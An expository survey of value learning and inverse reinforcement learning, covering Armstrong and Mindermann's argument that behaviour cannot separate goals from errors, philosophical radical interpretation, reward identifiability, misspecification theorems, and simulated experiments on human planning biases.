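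In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong argues that in physics it does not matter which of two theories we choose if they differ only by a double negative, because they give the same predictions. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish this theory from general relativity, so an engineer can use either. This is his answer to the worry that if simplicity cannot choose between such explanations, it is useless everywhere, since scientists could add a double negative to any theory.

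Different ways of dividing a person's behaviour into goals and errors can give the same predictions but lead a machine to act very differently. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee and does not take heroin. One explanation is that she would prefer to drink less coffee but cannot wake up without it. Another is that she would prefer to take heroin, since she would behave as though she wanted it once she had tried it, and is making a mistake by avoiding it. Both explanations fit everything she does. A machine trying to help her would take away her coffee if it accepted the first explanation and supply her with heroin if it accepted the second.

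Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2015 that this gap between prediction and judgement is the central difficulty. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, someone who has unlimited computing power and knows what a person would do in every situation has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considered even this version wide open. Progress in AI will probably make machines good at predicting people, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than her, it has to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, and predicting her more accurately does not show which those are.

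Christiano thought the problem was more serious for some tasks than for others. A person driving from one place to another behaves almost rationally, and a simple model of her errors is close enough. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warned that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising might be reproductive success, which people do not want a machine to pursue for them.

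### Other ways of measuring simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the endorsed pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the simplicity result is false in that language. For any two languages, program lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. They therefore consider only languages in which the basic steps, such as running a planner on a reward function or adding a minus sign, take short programs.

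Ordinary programming languages satisfy this condition, so the restriction is mild. But the objection does suggest that a designer could help by choosing the robot's language. English has single words for temptation, forgetfulness and wishful thinking, so the endorsed account of the smoker is short in English. If the robot's language had similar words, a preference for simplicity might lead it to sensible conclusions, but these would depend on the knowledge of people that the designer had built into the robot by choosing that language.

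Another proposal is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The greedy planner tries every available action, and its reward function runs the whole policy each time, so with ten actions it runs the policy ten times when once would do. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the tenfold increase adds only about 3.3 bits. Another adds the running time itself, which is a much heavier penalty. The indifferent pair avoids both penalties because it runs the policy once and never uses the reward function. The other two pairs can also avoid them if the planner can read the reward function's source code, detect that it is only a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy directly. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this, and it compares the degenerate pairs with the policy, so it too leaves open whether the endorsed pair is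 the quickest way to compute the policy.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest possible planners. Requiring the two to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann, would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not every useless pair. For example, a pair could meet the requirement by using the indifferent planner on weekdays and the greedy planner at weekends, which would put part of the policy in the planner and part in the reward function. The negative of the endorsed pair would also meet the requirement whenever the endorsed pair did, since adding minus signs barely changes the complexity of the planner or the reward function.

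A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* made the more substantial proposal of looking for a simple reward function that the person is good at achieving. This excludes the reward-minimising pair and breaks the tie between the endorsed pair and its negative. The commenter then noticed that it tends to select simple means instead of ends. For example, a woman who works to pay for her children's education is also good at acquiring money, and money is easier to describe. Rohin Shah, first author of the study on learning human biases, added that if people were unknowingly making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would, a machine that assumed they were good at getting what they wanted would conclude that they wanted that future.

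Another commenter thought that a few examples would be enough. That morning he had picked up a knife and used it to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he took this as enough to rule out any theory in which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong answer is easy to exclude but very many remain, and that someone who keeps adding examples until only the right answer is left has specified the person's goals by hand. The commenter answered that a single test can exclude a great many wrong answers at once. Neither had a way to count how many examples it would take. But a machine can learn about goals from the knife example only if it already knows that making the sandwich was not a mistake.

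In practice, machine learning developers use *regularisation*, which penalises a model during training for features such as large internal weights. They do not use Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can compute it in general. In an introduction to Armstrong's post, Shah finds the proof suggestive but notes that it does not clearly carry over to regularisation. The case against regularisation is therefore weaker than the case against the ideal version of Occam's razor. It would still be strange if a penalty on large weights happened to favour people's real goals over their opposites.

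### How people read one another

People still infer one another's goals every day. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when the other person's actions fail, which allows them to help. Someone who sees a stranger pulling at a door marked "push" knows at once that she wants to open it and is pulling by mistake.

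Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which must go beyond a preference for simplicity. For example, Armstrong notes in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that people usually agree about whether someone is angry and know that drunkenness impairs judgement. He describes learning values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could adopt the assumptions that people already make.

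It is not obvious how a machine would learn the rules people use to infer one another's goals. A commenter objected that these rules are as hard to identify from behaviour as the goals themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting them was no easier, but did not think the problem was insoluble. A machine could learn to predict when people will call something a mistake, since that is observable behaviour. But treating those verdicts as correct is a normative assumption, and the evidence from Slovic and Tversky suggests that the verdicts change with the arguments people have just heard.

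Armstrong's *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* gives an example of what can go wrong. An alien visitor comes from a species whose members are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion. She notices that people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and obey them in practice, and she concludes that the public praise is sincere. When someone calmly takes her aside to explain the error, her mistaken belief that calm, private statements are insincere leads her to discount the explanation. She may even pretend to agree out of politeness.

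One reader of the story objected that calm private speech is not a better guide to his values, or those of many people he knows. That weakens Armstrong's example but supports his broader argument, since even people disagree about which of their statements to trust. Armstrong says it is unclear whether a machine would need a few trivial assumptions or many subtle ones.

Philosophers of language and mind worked on a similar problem decades earlier. David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes and desires. In this problem, known as *radical interpretation*, the interpreter has more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because the physical facts include everything inside Karl's head. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis relied on a presumption built into everyday psychology, that people are more or less rational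 given what they believe and want. The presumption allows for plenty of mistakes, as long as people make sense most of the time.

Donald Davidson used a related *principle of charity*, under which an interpreter assigns meanings to a speaker's sentences so that as many as possible of the sentences the speaker accepts are true. Both philosophers therefore constrained interpretation before looking at the evidence about any particular person, as Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must.

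Lewis's constraints exclude some of the degenerate decompositions. As Elliott explains, a state counts as beliefs and desires that favour raising one's hand only if it typically causes an intention to do so. The indifferent planner fails this test because what a person wants makes no difference to what she does, and the reward-minimising planner fails because what she wants has the opposite effect. The greedy pair passes, because it describes a perfectly rational person with peculiar desires. Lewis needs his other group of constraints, the principles of humanity, to exclude it. These favour interpretations with recognisably human attitudes.

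Philosophers disagree about whether such constraints leave only one interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, observe that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires will interpret the same woman in three different ways. They then consider attempts to remove the ambiguity with theorems from decision theory, which derive a person's beliefs and desires from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. They argue that these attempts either leave several possible interpretations, do not apply to ordinary people, or require information that the interpreter cannot have. Elliott thinks it is a mistake to read Lewis's theory as depending on such theorems. On his account, Lewis accepted that everyday psychology has no settled answer in unusual cases, because people developed it for everyday use. That is reasonable for a theory of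 the mind, but it offers little guidance to a machine that has to act in an unusual case.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is loose, because a woman's desire to be healthy looks like a fact about her, not a claim about what she ought to do. Lewis thought that even the distinction between more and less rational behaviour was descriptive. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, however, Armstrong argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to adopt, not a fact about the agent, and that the interpretation seems natural only because people instinctively adopt the same one.

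The disagreement has practical consequences. If people's goals are facts, a machine could copy everyone's shared assumptions and still be wrong about what someone wants, whereas if goals are interpretations, those assumptions are part of what makes an answer right. The commenter who challenged Armstrong took the first view, and said he would reject any design that treated his current opinion of another person's values as final, because he might be misinformed or confused.

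### Looking inside Alice

The example of Alice, a poker player who may want either Bob's money or his affection, shows how much an observer can learn by reading the program behind a choice. Her cards and the five on the table leave 45 that she cannot see, so Bob could hold any of 990 pairs. Only one of these, the two remaining tens, beats her. Her chance of winning is 989 in 990 judging by the cards alone, but it might be only 20 per cent judging by Bob's confidence.

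In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong writes a program for Alice that mixes the two estimates and compares the result with one half. Its two settings are the weight on each estimate and the direction of the comparison.

| Estimate that Alice relies on | Estimated chance of winning | She calls if the chance is | Result | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cards | 99.9% | Above one half | Call | Wants money, expects to win |
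| Bob's manner | 20% | Above one half | Fold | Wants money, expects to lose |
| The cards | 99.9% | Below one half | Fold | Wants to lose, expects to win |
| Bob's manner | 20% | Below one half | Call | Wants to lose, expects to lose |

Two of the four programs call and two fold, and each pair includes one Alice who wants money and one who wants Bob.

Armstrong argues in *Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences* that neither asking Alice what she wants nor watching her for longer is reliable. People have strong motives to lie about both poker and attraction. If Alice played hard for money earlier in the evening, she may have done so because Bob would enjoy beating a strong opponent. Armstrong later conceded, in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that in practice people would probably work out which Alice they were dealing with by seeing how she responds to flirting, or what she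 does after glimpsing Bob's cards. But they would be relying on what they know about human beings. The theorem allows for an Alice who wants only Bob and yet behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants only money. She would be a very strange person, but an observer who knew nothing about people would have no reason to rule her out.

Reading the program has a similar limitation, because the natural interpretations in the table depend on the labels. The estimate based on the cards is fairly safe, since it rises as Alice's hand improves and could measure little else. The estimate based on Bob's manner is a number that falls when he looks confident. But Alice may believe Bob looks confident only when he is bluffing. A low number would then accompany hands she expects to win, and the program in the second row would fold in order to lose.

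*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* describes evidence that would justify the original label. If Bob shows his cards and his manner turns out to have gone with a strong hand, the number might fall further when he behaves that way again. Or the number might also depend on Alice's own cards and rise when they are better. In either case, it would behave as an estimate of her chances should, whatever the programmer called it.

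This test works less well for someone who is bad at estimating. Armstrong's second example is the word game Codenames, in which Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice choose "dolphin". Her program contains a map of how Bob associates words, and it leads her to choose "New York", which is on the coast. Each time she learns the right answer, the map gets worse. She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or trying to lose with a good one. Armstrong thinks an observer could still conclude that she was trying to win if the map belonged to a larger model that she used whenever she saw or thought about Bob. But the observer would be inferring the map's purpose from how it fitted into the rest of her mind, because its performance would suggest that she was trying to lose.

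With a human brain, the observer would have to supply the labels. Armstrong says in *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* that this would probably take fewer assumptions than working from behaviour alone, because someone could label one region a pleasure centre and another as involved in memory. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he suggests that when people imagine situations and mark some outcomes as better than others, a machine could treat those marks as the raw material of their preferences. A commenter was more optimistic about this approach than any other, but pointed out that people also imagine what others want. When Alice thinks about what Bob would like, her brain contains a model of his preferences as well as her own, and the machine needs a rule for telling which are hers.

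## What can be recovered once a model of human error is assumed

Since behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from her errors, most researchers assume a complete planner, meaning a model of how she turns goals into actions, and treat it as correct. Economists and computer scientists have worked out exactly what behaviour then reveals about her goals. They agree less about how much a slightly wrong planner distorts the inferred goals, and some of their theorems seem to contradict each other.

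### What noisy choices reveal

Suppose a noisily rational woman picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks tea equals the difference in value between the drinks divided by her noise level β. The odds are 73 to 27 and their logarithm is about 1, so the difference in value is about β. It could be 1 unit with β = 1, 10 units with β = 10, or 0.1 units with β = 0.1. She would pick tea equally often in all three cases, so watching her for longer would not distinguish them.

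Only this *value-to-noise ratio* can be inferred from her choices, but that is enough to compare the size of one difference in value with another. If she also picks tea over water 95 per cent of the time, the logarithm of those odds is about 3, so the gap between tea and water is about three times the gap between tea and coffee, whatever β is. These relative sizes are enough to find the best policy for her, which does not depend on the units, and to determine the sign of the deference incentive Δ, though not its size. They do not show how much she has at stake, because someone who chooses almost at random may not care about the outcome, or may care a great deal and choose badly.

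Economists use the same formula under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, but explain it differently. In their version, each option carries a random bonus or penalty that the woman can see and the observer cannot, and she picks the best option after taking it into account. In the machine learning version, she is rewarded for varying her choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching settings the two versions give the same probability for every action in every situation, so an observer cannot use any record of behaviour to determine which version is correct.

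The equivalence is convenient for statisticians but a problem for anyone designing a robot, because even a robot that knows every number in the formula can't tell whether a choice reflects what the person wants or is a mistake. On the economists' account, the woman who picks coffee 27 per cent of the time wants coffee on those days, while the usual reading of noisy rationality is that she is making a mistake. If the economists are right, she is perfectly rational, and the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues implies that a robot never loses by waiting for her decision. If she is making mistakes, the robot may lose by waiting.

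### Rewards that cancel along a path

Most decisions have consequences that arrive later, which creates a further ambiguity. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a student who finds studying unpleasant but does it every night to do well in a test. An observer who sees only the evenings could conclude that she likes studying.

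Watching the test as well does not show whether the student studies because she enjoys it or because she wants to be prepared. Suppose she values a reward one day away at 0.9 times its value today. She may enjoy an evening's study, at 2 units, and care nothing about being prepared the next day. Or she may dislike the study, at −7 units, and value being prepared at 10. On the evening before, being prepared is worth 9 to her, so studying is again worth 2 overall and she makes the same choices.

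The second reward function comes from the first by *potential shaping*. To shape a reward function, assign any number Φ to each situation. Then add Φ of the current situation to the reward for every action, and subtract the discounted average Φ of the situation that follows:

new R(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 for the student. Φ is 10 when she is prepared and 0 otherwise. Along any path, each step subtracts an amount that the next step adds back, so only the Φ of the starting situation remains. All paths from the same start therefore gain the same amount, and their ranking does not change.

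If the planner is noisily rational and the observer knows the noise level, the discount factor and the dynamics (the chance that each action leads to each next situation), the only ambiguity left is potential shaping, because two reward functions over situations and actions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by it. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in economics, part of a literature that Rust helped to found, and to its machine learning counterpart, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

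Cao and colleagues state it constructively. Choose any number v(s) for how good it is to be in each situation. Exactly one reward function then gives the observed policy π and those values:

R(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)].

The person's policy gives the first term, but nothing in their behaviour restricts v. With 1,000 situations and five actions in each, there are 5,000 rewards to find. The five probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 4,000 independent numbers. The remaining 1,000 are the values of v, one for each situation. Assuming a planner still narrows down the rewards a great deal, because without one all 5,000 are undetermined, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

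The reward values that can't be inferred do no harm if a robot uses the inferred rewards in the environment where it learned them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this holds for the standard planners but isn't guaranteed in a new environment. For example, suppose an AI tutor could leave a student fully prepared without any studying. This would help her if she dislikes studying, but if she enjoys it, the tutor would take away the only part she liked.

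Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, often at zero. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model. Kang proves that this assumption determines all the other rewards, and calls it a normalisation, not a restriction. A model with this assumption can fit any behaviour in the environment where the data came from. But suppose being prepared is worth 10 to the student, whatever she does next. An analyst who assumes that doing nothing is always worth zero to her will conclude that she enjoys studying, and would then give the tutor bad advice.

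A safer way to identify the reward function is to gather richer evidence. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same goals under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. Changing the environment is more practical, since few people can change how much they discount the future when asked. Another approach is to assume that the rewards have some structure. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) let goals vary over time and look for the reward function that changes least often, which their algorithm finds exactly. They present this as a form of Occam's razor. It works better here than it did for Armstrong and Mindermann because the planner is already fixed, which rules out the degenerate decompositions.

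Once the reward is identifiable, the estimate improves quickly with more data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data gives about a tenth of the squared error. The same guarantee applies when the assumed planner is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward function instead of the true one. More data can therefore make the learner more certain of a wrong answer, and the size of the error depends on the planner.

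### A wrong noise level

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) considers a learner that assumes a person follows one planner when she follows another. The paper calls the assumed planner *robust* to this mistake if, whatever the person's goals are, every reward function the learner could infer is equivalent to hers. The assumed planner must also lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and it must be able to produce any behavior the person might show. The definition assumes unlimited data.

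The meaning of robustness then depends on how "equivalent" is defined. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters when a robot cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

In the weaker sense, noisy rationality is robust to any planner that gives every action some chance of being chosen and gives the best actions the highest chance. A person can therefore depart from the formula in many ways, as long as she most often does the best thing in each situation.

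In the stronger sense, it tolerates only a wrong noise level. A learner that assumes β = 1 for someone whose β is 5 gets all her rewards wrong by a factor of five but still ranks every policy correctly. This holds only if her noise level is the same for every choice. Suppose a woman chooses correctly about her dishes 88 per cent of the time and about her medicine 73 per cent of the time. The log odds are 2 and 1, so a learner that assumes a single noise level concludes that the dishes matter twice as much. But the right choice may be worth 1 unit for the dishes, where her noise level is 0.5, and 10 units for the medicine, where it is 10. The learner still finds the best policy, since she usually chooses correctly in both cases, but it wrongly ranks the dishes above the medicine, so a robot with time for only one task would do the dishes.

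Someone who usually stops her robot from calling a doctor when she needs one fails even the weaker test, because her most frequent choice is the wrong one. Assuming perfect rationality is worse, because that assumption is not robust in either sense to any mistake. This is a good reason to prefer the noisy model, even though neither model describes people accurately.

### A wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics

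The same paper's results on the model's other parameters are much less reassuring. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, a learner may infer a reward function whose best policies differ from those of her own. The same is true of the assumed dynamics. The discounting result applies to any planner whose output does not change under potential shaping, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next in the environment. The dynamics result applies to any planner whose output does not change when reward moves between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Perfect rationality and noisy rationality meet both conditions on the planner, as do most natural alternatives.

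Skalse and Abate called this standard strict because it required exactly the same best policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that no such guarantee exists.

This requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. A *STARC metric* removes the parts of each reward function that cannot affect how it ranks policies, rescales both functions to the same length, and then takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if their rankings are exactly opposite. A planner is now ε-robust to a mistake if the learner's reward function is always within ε of the person's, with the same side conditions as before.

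With this measure, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two rescaled reward functions.

A small mistake about a person's discount factor can make the inferred rewards favour the wrong choice. Suppose a woman can have a treat today, worth 90 to her, or a better one tomorrow, worth 100.5. Her discount factor is 0.90, so waiting is worth 90.45. With a noise level of 1, she waits 61 per cent of the time. The learner knows her noise level and the value of today's treat but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. To explain her choices, it infers that tomorrow's treat is worth 99.4, because 0.91 × 99.4 is about 90.45. At her real discount factor, a treat worth 99.4 tomorrow is worth only 89.5 today, so the inferred rewards favour taking today's treat, although she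 prefers to wait.

Wrong dynamics can do even more damage. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, and the learner believes they are equally likely. If the woman's choices imply that the action is worth 1 on average, the outcomes could be worth 2 and 0, or −1,000 and 1,002, and her behaviour gives the learner no reason to prefer either pair. But if the true odds are 51 to 49 in favour of the first outcome, the action is worth 1.02 on average under the first pair and about −19 under the second.

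Skalse and Abate also consider an assumed planner whose predicted policy is always close to the right one, whatever the source of the error. A planner can withstand such errors only if very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different policies. They prove that no planner that responds smoothly to rewards has this property. For example, opposite preferences produce nearly the same behaviour in someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee. If tea is better by a hundredth of her noise level, she picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and if coffee is better by the same amount, she picks tea 49.75 per cent of the time.

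All these examples rely on values that nearly cancel. That limits the harm in the treats example, where a robot that acted on the learner's conclusion would leave the woman 0.45 worse off, out of 90.45. The STARC metric counts the reversal as a complete error because it rescales the rewards and so ignores how large the loss is. It is the right measure for someone who wants a guarantee about ranking, but it treats some mistakes that do little harm as severe.

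A designer could also exclude the troublesome reward functions in advance. For instance, if only one step in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, and a mistake about it may do no harm. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might preserve some guarantees, but the person's real reward function must also satisfy them. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examine the rewards it produces.

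### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether improving a model of human behaviour also improves the rewards inferred from it. A list of numbers called parameters determines the reward function, and the learner picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the model of behaviour by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of what the person does. The divergence is 0 when the two agree, and about 0.01 when a coin is fair but the model gives heads a probability of 57 per cent.

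A learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even when its assumed planner looks accurate by a demanding standard. In any environment with a continuous range of actions, for any assumed planner, any set of observations and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, even though their policy differs from the assumed one by less than ε in every situation and for every possible reward function.

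The construction starts with the assumed planner and a true reward far from the one the learner will infer. It changes the planner only for that reward, giving a very high probability density to a tiny interval around each action in the data. This makes the observed actions the most probable ones under the true reward, but the policy as a whole hardly changes because the intervals are so narrow.

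In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers or high ones. The learner sees one number, close to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but she has a quirk that makes her a billion times as likely to pick a number from the tiny interval containing that one. If the number is 0.99 and the interval is a trillionth wide, the divergence is about 0.01, the same as for the two coins, yet the learner has made nearly the largest possible error about θ.

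Hong and colleagues say the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values, which is a little too strong. An estimate in the middle of a range is at most half the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the range squared. But it is still true, and more important, that the error does not shrink along with ε.

They consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice, and the illustration supports this view. Each point in the woman's favourite interval is more probable than any point outside it, but the interval is so small that she would pick a number in it only about six times in 10,000. The learner went wrong because it received data that she would hardly ever produce.

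Their main theorem therefore averages over the data that the person would produce. It also needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Plot the logarithm of the probability of an action against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. As the parameter increases, the action may become more likely and then less likely, but once it has started to become less likely it cannot recover. Under this condition,

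average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed policies.

Halving the planner's divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred reward. This divergence is measured only for the true reward and the situations the person actually reaches, so the planner's errors elsewhere don't affect the limit.

The published proof assumes that a term is never negative, but it can be. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The inferred reward fits the behaviour at least as well as the true reward. The true reward fits imperfectly only because the assumed planner is wrong, so the two rewards differ in fit by at most the divergence. Since the curve bends by at least c, the two rewards must be close together if they fit almost equally well. This argument requires log-concavity only of the assumed planner, so a designer can check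 that condition without knowing how people really choose.

The strength of the bound depends on c. For a noisily rational choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the curvature is p(1 − p)/β², where β is the noise level. With β = 1 and probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent, c is about 0.2, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the squared error to about 0.1. Raising β to 10 raises this limit to about 10. In both cases the inferred value is within about β/3 of the true value, so the guarantee is weaker in absolute terms for people whose choices are noisier.

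Log-concavity can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up from the centre is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As the parameter increases, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which breaks the condition. They warn that someone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could unknowingly make a catastrophic error.

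Limits on the divergence can also be derived for particular biases. If the person and the assumed planner differ only in their discount factors, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between those factors. A similar limit holds for mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. These limits can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the first limit allows a divergence of up to 500.

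### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Because the formulas are so loose, the experiments matter more. Hong and colleagues first simulated people on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, which the learner had to infer from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. A nearer stopping point was worth 1, and lava squares trapped anyone who stepped on them. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance and took dangerous routes to the goal. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the stopping point. In both cases, small divergences gave small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

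The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in, and each test was repeated on ten data sets of 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The pattern was the same as on the grids.

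For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled behaviour. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, so they crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. The researchers started with a learner that assumed near-perfect play, then gradually mixed the imitation into its assumed planner. As the planner became more human, the estimate of the pad's position improved, and small modelling errors never produced a terrible estimate. A further test kept the assumed planner fixed and varied the player between perfect and human, with similar results.

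These tests are encouraging about natural biases, but they were easy in two ways. Each reward function had only one unknown number, so there was nothing like the student's choice between enjoying study and wanting to be prepared. The researchers also improved the planner by mixing in the policy that had generated the data. A designer trying to correct a model of real people doesn't have that policy and could make the model worse.

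### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that a small error in the discount factor produces at most a proportionally small error in the reward, while Skalse and Abate conclude that it can produce a large one. Both are right, because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

| Result | Reward functions allowed | Measure of error | Effect of a small modelling error |
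|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate on discounting and dynamics | All, including those that behaviour cannot tell apart | Difference in how they rank policies | Can be large |
| Hong and colleagues, the construction | Only those with a unique best fit to the data | Squared distance between parameters | Can be large, on data the person would rarely produce |
| Hong and colleagues, the bound | Only those with a unique best fit to the data | Squared distance, averaged over typical data | At most proportional |

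Hong and colleagues' result depends mostly on the assumption that there is a unique best fit. They make this assumption openly, because they regard identifiability as separate from misspecification. It rules out potential shaping, and with it the huge rewards that cancel each other until the model gets discounting or dynamics slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases. They are right about general reward functions, but an engineer who needs to estimate a single number, such as how much a driver dislikes hills, may be able to satisfy it.

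The rest of the difference between the two results comes from how they measure error. The example of the woman with the two treats satisfies Hong and colleagues' assumption, because the learner has only one unknown to estimate. The learner infers that tomorrow's treat is worth 99.4 instead of 100.5, an error of about 1 per cent, which is the kind of result Hong and colleagues predict. But it also puts the treats in the wrong order, as Skalse and Abate warn. Skalse and Abate criticise distance between rewards as a measure because two reward functions can be very close and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede that in some environments a small error in the reward would lead to a large loss, so their bound does not limit how badly a robot might perform somewhere new.

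Reversing a preference between two nearly equal treats does little harm, so distance may seem the better measure for a robot that wants to avoid serious harm. But the bound limits the error in multiples of the person's noise level. A third of a noise level is trivial if she chooses well, but it may be large if she chooses badly about something important. The robot cannot learn from her choices which is true, because they reveal only the ratio of value to noise.

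## Experiments on simulated people whose goals are known

Theorems show what a learner could infer from unlimited data, but not how well an actual program does with a few thousand examples and a plausible assumption about people. To measure that, researchers need to know what the person wanted, so they can check the program's answer against it.

Experimenters cannot reliably learn a real person's reward function by asking. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider asking volunteers for their reward functions as well as observing them. The experimenters would still have to interpret the replies, and if they misjudged the biases behind them, the replies would not correct their mistake. They also cannot choose a volunteer's biases, since everyone has a mixture. Simulating a person avoids both problems. The researchers write her reward function, give her a planner with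 a known flaw, let a program observe her, and compare what it infers with what they wrote.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues used simulated people to test whether a neural network could learn how people err, instead of researchers specifying it in advance. The simulated people move around random 14-by-14 grids in which some squares are walls and seven carry a reward or a penalty. At each step, a person tries to move in one of four directions or stays put, but a move sometimes carries her sideways instead.

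The study covers five biases. Two of them, naive and sophisticated planning, come from the way people discount the future. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, people typically choose to wait the extra day, but when the 30 days are up they sometimes take the $100. A *naive* planner does not foresee such reversals, so she sets out for a large reward, passes a small one and gives in to it. A *sophisticated* planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A *myopic* planner sees only nearby rewards. An *overconfident* planner underestimates the chance of slipping and passes close to the penalties, while an *underconfident* one overestimates it and takes wide detours around them.

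An optimal planner brings the number of simulated people to six. Each also has a noisy version, who evaluates her options the same way but chooses among them in the noisily rational way. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each of these twelve people, and each demonstration was the person's full policy on a new grid.

No learner can separate a person's goals from their errors without some assumption. Shah and colleagues first make the modest assumption that a person plans in the same way on all sufficiently similar grids. This isn't enough, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome would also satisfy it, so they also assume either that the researcher knows what the person wants on some of the grids or that the person is close to optimal.

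Both methods use a *value iteration network*, which has a planning procedure built into its layers. That procedure, *value iteration*, is the usual way to plan on a grid. It gives every square a value and then updates the values repeatedly. In each round, a square's value becomes its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best move from it is likely to lead. Once the values stop changing, they show the best move from every square. In the network, adjustable weights determine how squares affect their neighbours. The version in this study runs for ten rounds.

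The network's output changes smoothly with both the weights and the rewards, so gradient descent can adjust either. Gradient descent makes many small changes to a set of numbers, each in the direction that reduces an error, which here is the mismatch between the network's policy and the person's. Adjusting the weights while the rewards stay fixed teaches the network to plan as she does. Adjusting the rewards while the weights stay fixed gives an estimate of what she wants, assuming she plans as the network does.

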